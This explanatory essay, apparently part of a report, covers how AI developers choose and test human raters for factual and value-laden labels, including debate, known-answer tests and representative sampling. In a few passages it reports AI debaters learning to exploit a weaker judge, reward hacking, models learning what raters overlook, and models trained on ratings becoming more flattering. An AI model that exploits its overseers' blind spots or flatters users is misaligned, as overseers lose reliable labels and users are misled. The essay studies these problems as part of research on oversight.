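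Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which researchers trained AI debaters against a weaker AI judge. Accuracy on math problems rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Another 2026 study found that training with debate led to less *reward hacking* (earning a high score without doing the task as intended) than ordinary training on AI feedback. How much models exploit a judge's weaknesses therefore depends partly on whether another model is rewarded for exposing the errors.

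The experiments with human judges described above probably understate the problem, because the researchers never trained the AI against the people judging it. The detective-story debates come closest, since they included attempts to exploit people's biases, but the researchers had instructed the models to make those attempts. A model that learned from thousands of labels what its raters overlook could be much more persuasive.

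### Harder tests

If training changes the errors a model makes, a developer can keep updating the test. It could pay specialists to slowly check a sample of answers that its raters recently approved, then turn the errors they find into new known-answer questions. A rater who does well on these would be catching mistakes that other raters missed. The cost rises as the model improves. If 1% of approved answers are wrong, a specialist has to check about 100 to find one error, so a test with 40 new questions would require about 4,000 checks.

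Bowkis and colleagues suggest some cheaper sources of hard questions. Researchers can use tasks that are easy for specialists to check but hard for non-specialists, then test which kinds of help allow the non-specialists to reach the specialists' verdicts. They can also use research problems solved after the AI model's training data ends, so that the answers are known but aren't in that data. For a tougher test, one team could have an AI hide errors in a set of research papers while another team tries to find them.

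None of these tests can show whether raters catch errors that every specialist misses, because those errors never enter the answer key. Still, if the raters who do best on checkable questions at one level of difficulty are usually the best at the next, the developer has some reason to expect the pattern to continue a little further. If the ranking changes at every level, the developer has little reason to trust any of the scores as a guide to performance on the target questions.

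The proportion of errors matters as well as their difficulty. Half the items on a test might be faulty, whereas a rater at work may see hundreds of acceptable answers in a row. AISI lists staying attentive in such conditions as a problem for people who check AI systems for rare failures. A developer can test for this by hiding faulty answers in ordinary work at a realistic rate. At a rate of one in 100, a rater who labels 1,000 items a week would see only ten.

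### Help from AI

A developer can also give raters an AI assistant. In a Google DeepMind study, *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) found that an assistant made raters more accurate at checking facts in AI outputs. Raters relied on it too much when it displayed its own verdict, explanation and confidence, but trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. Jain and colleagues also got better results by combining human and AI ratings according to the AI's confidence than by using either alone.

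AI-written help doesn't always benefit raters. In Recchia and colleagues' second study, AI-written research suggestions brought no overall benefit, and experts judged only about 40% of them likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. In their first study, some participants read AI-written arguments for both possible answers before talking to the chatbot. This didn't make them more accurate overall, but it did make them more accurate when the model was wrong, which is when a developer most needs its raters.

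Giving raters an assistant changes which raters a developer should choose. A tool that finds evidence may help raters who are good at weighing evidence a lot, but it adds little for those who are already excellent at finding it. A developer that plans to provide an assistant should therefore test raters with it and include questions the assistant gets wrong. Otherwise, the raters who trust it most will get the highest scores.

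### Whether raters know when they are right

If raters can tell which of their judgements are sound, a developer could avoid the problem by relying only on those, even on target questions. The confidence weighting on AISI's agenda is a milder version of this idea. Weighting people by how well their confidence matches their accuracy still requires questions with known answers to measure the match.

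Carro and colleagues found some support for filtering judgements by the judges' stated confidence. After debate, their judges were right 61.3% of the time overall, and 74% of the time when they stated a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. Raising the cut-off to 85 improved accuracy by only one more point and left just 27.6% of the judgements. A developer that applied that stricter filter would probably lose many of its labels on the hardest questions.

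Weighting votes by confidence helped less. Groups that used weighted votes were right 65.3% of the time after debate, compared with 62.5% for ordinary majority votes. Both had improved by about 19 points from before the debate, so the weighting contributed little to the gain. Discussion, which AISI also suggested, made no difference in this experiment. Individual accuracy was 63.0% before people talked and 62.2% afterwards.

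A persuasive AI can also change how confident raters are. The freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' second study became more confident in the AI's answers after researching them, even when the answers were wrong. The researchers suspect that confirming any part of an answer made people more confident, even if that part had no bearing on whether the conclusion was right. If a model learns to write answers that raters confidently approve, a filter that keeps only confident labels will keep the model's most convincing errors. Developers should therefore measure how well confidence matches accuracy on recent errors from the model they are training, and repeat the measurement as the model changes.

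AISI also asks whether raters should have more time to reflect. More time per label means fewer labels, and raters may do best to divide their time unevenly, because extra thought helps little when a choice is obvious or far too hard. They would have to recognize the questions in between, where more thought could change their answer. A developer could test whether they can do this by having them quickly answer questions with known answers, letting them return to the ones they choose, and checking whether their second answers are better.

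## Choosing raters for questions of value and taste

Careful, well-informed people disagree about whether a joke is offensive, whether a summary of the abortion debate is balanced, what to tell someone who is thinking of cutting off a parent, and whether a chatbot should sound cheerful. Checking can't settle these questions the way a specialist with enough time can usually settle whether a legal argument was sound. The developer still needs raters for them, but methods that find accurate raters on factual questions may here only find raters who share an opinion.

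### How a quality filter removes a minority

Suppose ten raters mark 100 chatbot answers as offensive or not. Seven raters belong to a country's religious majority and three to a minority. All ten agree on 80 of the answers. The other 20 are jokes about the minority's customs, which the minority raters find offensive and the majority raters don't. One majority rater is also careless, and records the opposite of their own view on 2 of the jokes and 8 of the other answers. The designers, who share the majority's view, have also labelled all 100 answers.

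| Raters | Average agreement with the other nine | Agreement with the designers |
|---|---|---|
| Six careful majority raters | 92.2% | 100% |
| One careless majority rater | 84.7% | 90% |
| Three careful minority raters | 83.8% | 80% |

The minority raters rank last on both measures, below a rater who isn't paying attention. If the developer requires 87% agreement with its own labels, as Meta did in one of its tests, it will keep the careless rater and drop all three minority raters. The data then look better, because average agreement between pairs of raters rises from 88.9% to 97.1%, but the share of "offensive" labels on the 20 jokes falls from 31% to 1%.

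Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, call this *perspectival homogenization*, which happens when some step in building an AI system suppresses relevant disagreement without good reason. Even without a filter, a majority vote among all ten raters would have erased the minority's view of the jokes, and so would recruiting only from the majority.

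Real raters can disagree with a company's own experts more than in this example. For *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), 123 people in the United States judged the safety of the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. In-house experts, who also write the guidelines for raters, labelled the conversations too. They disagreed with the crowd's majority verdict on 34% of them, and in nearly all of these cases the experts said the conversation was unsafe and the crowd said it was safe. Someone who always gave the crowd's verdict would therefore match the experts only 66% of the time and fail a screen like OpenAI's, which has a 75% cut-off. That is reasonable if the labels are meant to apply company policy, but if they are meant to show what the public thinks, the screen removes the people who best represent it.

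### How much a rater's background matters

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, had 1,500 people from 75 countries talk to 21 language models and rate the replies. The models' ranking depended on who was rating. One model fell seven places among participants in Asia, and another rose seven places among participants in Africa. Some of this variation could reflect what people chose to talk about, but participants who asked nearly identical questions, such as whether God exists, still rated the answers differently.

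The researchers then simulated what happens when a small group picks a model for everybody. They drew people at random from the US participants, found the group's favourite model, and looked at how the rest had rated it. Groups of 100 men tended to pick models that the full US sample liked less than those picked by groups of 100 drawn from everyone. Groups of 100 white participants picked models that the full sample rated well on average, but non-white participants were worse off, which a developer looking only at the average would have missed. Even the most popular model was the first choice only 45% of the time.

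A rater's demographic group predicts very little about their labels. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, analysed three datasets in which people judged offensiveness or safety, including DICES. No single trait, such as age or gender, explained more than 6.2% of the differences between people labelling the same item, and in DICES none explained more than 1.7%. Two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two people from different groups.

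Both findings can be true. Suppose two groups are the same size, and 40% of one and 50% of the other find an answer offensive. Two people from the same group will agree 51% of the time on average, and two people from different groups will agree 50% of the time. Group membership explains about 1% of the variation in labels. Yet a developer that asked only the first group would record 40% instead of the 45% for both groups combined. Adding more raters from that group would not correct this, just as it would not correct a shared error.

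Some apparent differences between groups of raters disappear under closer analysis. If ten women and ten men each label 500 posts, one unusually strict woman contributes 500 strict labels. If the analysis treats all 10,000 labels as independent, her strictness can look like a difference between women and men. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) compared a simple analysis of tweet labels with one that accounted for differences between individual raters and between tweets. In the second analysis, gender had no significant effect, and most of the variation came from the tweets.

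A rater's background seems to matter most when the content concerns it. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) gives the example of LGBTQ raters judging homophobic content. But a developer shouldn't infer a person's view from their group, the mistake that *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) is named after. Fazelpour and Fleisher likewise distinguish belonging to a marginalized group from having the insight that the experience of belonging can bring. To find out whether an answer would humiliate a wheelchair user, the developer should recruit several wheelchair users and ask what they have encountered, since one person can't speak for all.

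If individuals differ so much, a developer might try training a separate model on each user's own labels. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 of the PRISM participants back after two years to compare models without knowing which was which. People preferred a model tuned to their own earlier ratings to a generic one, but it did only slightly better than a model trained on everyone's pooled ratings. The earlier ratings were old and fairly few per person, so individual tuning might work better with newer or more plentiful ratings. Still, a varied pool of raters seems to capture much of what individual users like.

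### Representative samples and their limits

When labels are meant to show what a population thinks, the standard approach is to use a *representative sample*. Ideally, the developer draws people at random from the whole population. In practice, it usually recruits volunteers until the group matches the census on traits such as age and gender. PRISM includes two such samples of about 300 people each, one from Britain and one from the United States, the only countries for which the recruitment site offered them.

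Matching a sample of raters to the census on a few traits doesn't guarantee that it matches on others. The PRISM samples were matched on age, ethnicity and gender, and there was still some skew even on these. All participants spoke English and had signed up for paid online studies. They could easily differ from their neighbours in religion, politics or how much time they spend with chatbots, and any of these might affect their labels more than age does.

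A sample can also include too few members of a small group to estimate their views accurately. A group that makes up 2% of the population will have about six members in a sample of 300. If half the group objects to an answer, an estimate from six people will typically be off by 20 percentage points, compared with 5 points for an estimate from 100. The developer can recruit extra members of the group, then give the whole group a combined weight of 2% when calculating the population's view. DICES recruited in a similar way, aiming for equal numbers from four ethnic groups and three age groups.

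Coyne distinguishes two reasons for recruiting raters widely. A developer that wants to learn what a community believes needs people in proportion to their numbers. If it wants to learn what could harm people, it needs raters with a wide range of experience, regardless of their share of the population, because those at risk may be the only ones who see the danger.

Even when the pool is representative, the few raters who judge a particular answer may not be. If five raters are drawn at random for each answer, a group that makes up 10% of the pool will have no member on about 59% of the panels (0.9⁵). For answers that particularly concern the group, the developer has to assign some of the group's members deliberately.

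Finally, somebody has to choose which population the raters should represent. A chatbot's current users, the citizens of one country and everyone its answers might affect would give different results, and no sampling method can determine which group to use.

### Testing raters for consistency

A developer can't mark a rater's opinion right or wrong, but it can check whether the rater scores the same answer consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for people in the PRISM dataset who had scored an identical answer more than once. One participant gave a chatbot's routine reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

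The researchers examined 44 cases where the two scores differed by at least 15 points on the 100-point scale. They judged that in 25 cases the person had no real opinion to report, as with the greeting, and that in another 14 the person had probably formed a view on the spot. For example, one person gave 87, and later 54, to a noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The reply could seem fair-minded or evasive, depending on what the person had in mind at the time.

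A rater whose scores for a greeting swing from 10 to 100 gives the developer no useful information. But someone who wavers over the Kanye reply may have a weak preference, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on weak preferences can be reasonable. If a person picks answer A three times out of four, the developer can record the preference as 75%. The developer should therefore judge carelessness mainly by items on which a thoughtful person would have no reason to waver.

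Few datasets contain repeats, so for PluriHarms, the dataset of harmfulness scores, the researchers also used an *inconsistency ratio*. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each rater:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within a theme / average variance of random sets of the same rater's scores

Each random set has as many prompts as the theme. A ratio well below 1 means the rater gives similar scores to prompts on the same theme. A ratio of about 1 means the theme makes no difference to the scores.

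This ratio is a doubtful measure of consistency because it can penalize raters for noticing differences between prompts. Suppose five prompts about animals range from a question for a vet to a request for torture methods. A rater who gives them 10, 20, 50, 80 and 90 has a variance of 1,000 within the theme. If random sets of this rater's scores also have a variance of 1,000, the ratio is 1, and the rater appears to be scoring at random. Someone who gives all five prompts 80 gets a ratio of 0, the best possible.

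The finding that "consistent" raters were stricter is based on this ratio, so it may partly reflect people who condemn whole topics. Verdicts also changed whichever half of the raters was selected. In simulated panels of five, drawing all five from the more consistent half changed the majority verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing them from the less consistent half changed it on 11.

Repeating items word for word avoids the problem with themes and is cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, so that each person sees 15 to 20 repeats. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 project. Rewording an item instead tests whether scores stay the same when the wording changes. On three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words, 16.7% of the paired scores differed by more than 30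 points.

A rater can pass all these tests and still misunderstand the job. One person might always take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean comforting. Both would be consistent, and their disagreement would look like a difference in values. The developer would have to interview them, or ask about information and comfort separately, to learn that they were interpreting the word differently.

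### Whether moral philosophers make better raters

Ethicists have the most obvious credentials for moral questions. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested whether professional philosophers' moral judgements were steadier than those of other academics and people outside universities. Participants judged pairs of moral dilemmas in different orders. In one famous pair, someone can save five people from a runaway vehicle, in one case by pushing a man into its path and in the other by diverting it towards one person. People who consider the pushing case first tend to judge the diversion more harshly.

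The order shouldn't matter to someone with a settled view, but it affected the philosophers about as much as everyone else. It also affected which general principles they later endorsed. In a 2015 follow-up, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait and encouraged them to consider other versions of the case. This didn't reduce the effects of order or wording. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on the issue or already had a stable opinion about it.

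The philosopher Regina Rini objected that these experiments used dilemmas that philosophers already know. A philosopher who recognizes a case is doing a different task from someone seeing it for the first time, so comparing them is weak evidence about expertise. This criticism is fair, but it is still awkward that people who knew the cases well were so easily swayed. Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann later tested ethicists and laypeople for five biases. The ethicists also showed some of them, but were slightly less biased than laypeople in some cases.

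Another reply is that these experiments measured quick verdicts, while philosophers' skill lies in building and criticizing arguments over months. That may well be right, but raters mostly give quick verdicts too, so a degree in ethics is a poor reason to give extra weight to someone's choice between two answers. It might be a better reason to hire them to write the criteria, or to find considerations other raters have overlooked.

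### Testing what raters know about facts and other people

Many judgements of value depend on facts. A rater can't tell whether a summary of a debate about rent control is balanced without knowing what each side argues. The developer can test for this knowledge with known-answer questions, provided it draws them from both sides. People tend to know the facts that suit their own position, so a one-sided quiz would favour raters who hold that side's view.

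A harder test is to have raters write the best case for a position they reject, then ask its supporters whether it sounds like something one of them would write. The economist Bryan Caplan calls this an ideological Turing test. Someone who passes may still have strong opinions, but knows what a summary of that position should contain.

For questions about what a community finds offensive, Coyne suggests that some people may be unusually good detectors of its beliefs. He offers no data, but a developer could test the idea by asking a representative sample of the community whether they object to each of 40 answers, having raters predict the share who would object to each, and keeping the raters whose predictions were closest. The raters' own opinions wouldn't affect their scores.

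A rater who can accurately predict how a community would judge an answer could save a lot of money. If 60% of the community would object to an answer, the share who object among five members drawn at random will typically be off by 22 points. It takes 24 people to bring the typical error down to 10 points. One rater whose predictions are usually within about 10 points is therefore as informative about that answer as a panel of 24.

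Over thousands of answers, however, the panels have an advantage because their errors are random and largely cancel out in training. A predictor who underestimates how much older people dislike swearing will do so every time. Predictors may also know their own group much better than others, so the developer should test predictions for each group separately. And if the point of asking people is to let them decide, predicting their answers can't replace asking them.

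### Removing carelessness without removing opinions

Preserving disagreement among raters can make a system fairer, since the people a filter removes may be those whom the system's mistakes will hurt. It can also make the system more accurate. González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024) argue in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?* that the blind spots of one point of view often become visible only when it is compared with another. They cite primatology, where explanations of social hierarchies emphasized males until more women entered the field and noticed the active role of females. Fazelpour and Fleisher similarly argue that disagreement is useful on complex factual tasks, not only on questions of taste.

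Neither paper asks developers to keep every label. Fazelpour and Fleisher want to preserve only relevant disagreement. González Barman and colleagues draw on an account of objectivity that allows extreme positions, such as racist ones, to be excluded. That seems sensible, but a developer that decides which positions are extreme is filtering by its own values. It should at least say so instead of presenting the exclusion as quality control.

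The case for filtering is that careless labels also misrepresent people. If 10% of a community objects to an answer but a fifth of the raters click yes or no at random, the labels will show about 18% objecting. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) criticize the view that every response to a subjective task is equally valid, because some disagreement always comes from mistakes, tiredness and unclear instructions.

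They also warn against trying to eliminate disagreement by making the rules more and more detailed. In one study of television violence, researchers pushed so hard for agreement that their raters put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. The labels were reliable, but few viewers would have thought they described violence.

Developers can avoid much of this conflict by removing raters only for poor work, whatever their conclusions. The DICES researchers dropped 19 of their 123 raters for working suspiciously fast, giving every conversation the same label, or showing other signs of poor work. Their stated reasons did not include disagreeing with the majority. In the example with ten raters, showing them some items twice would have exposed the careless rater without flagging the minority.

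Even this kind of filter can change the demographic balance of a pool. The DICES filter removed 14 of 61 men but 5 of 62 women. Developers should compare the pool's makeup before and after filtering, and replace each person they drop with someone from the same group who passes the same checks.

A careful, consistent and representative pool of raters can still reward the wrong things. Models trained on PRISM participants' ratings became more flattering and more inclined to build a relationship with the user. People liked this in short conversations, but Kirk, Liu and colleagues worry about its long-term effects. The participants reported their tastes correctly, but their ratings don't show whether a chatbot should satisfy those tastes.

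### Choosing different raters for different parts of a label

A single label often mixes several questions. Suppose a user asks whether the country should accept more refugees. A rater who marks the chatbot's answer as bad might mean that a statistic is wrong, that a phrase is insulting, that the chatbot shouldn't take sides, or that the tone is stiff. Coyne's proposal to split labels into parts would send each of these questions to different people:

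| Part of the label | Who should judge it | How to check the raters |
|---|---|---|
| Is the statistic right? | People who know the subject | Questions with known answers |
| Is the phrase offensive? | A cross-section of the community, or good predictors of its views | The sample's make-up, or surveys |
| Should the chatbot take sides? | A representative group whose decision binds the developer | Whether the selection was fair and the developer complied |
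| Is the tone right? | People who follow the company's style | Agreement with the designers |

The recommendations about who should judge follow Coyne, who would let the company decide style because he thinks nobody else has a moral claim to do so. On politics, he would ask the public even where the facts are clear. For example, he thinks whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election is partly a question of democratic legitimacy.

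The split makes filtering raters safer, because the developer can set a strict test for the statistic without removing anyone from the vote on taking sides. It also makes disagreement easier to interpret. If raters disagree about the statistic, some of them are wrong, and the developer can investigate. Disagreement about taking sides gives the developer information about public opinion.

Questions of fact and questions of value can't always be separated cleanly. González Barman and colleagues cite work in the philosophy of science that holds there is no sharp line between values concerned with truth and other values. In the refugee example, a specialist can confirm that a crime statistic is correct, but whether the answer should mention it depends on what the reader needs to know and how the statistic might affect refugees. A developer could give that question to both groups and let the specialists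 explain the facts to the representative group before it votes.

If the developer can't split the question in advance, it can ask raters for their reasons and sort the labels afterwards. In *Labels have Human Values*, Parappan and Henao (2026) group labels whose written reasons express similar values, then train a model to predict how people with each set of values would respond. They use demographic groups as a stand-in only when reasons aren't available. On several datasets, their method preserved minority views better than earlier methods. The developer still has to decide which group's answer the chatbot should follow, but can do so knowing what each group thinks.
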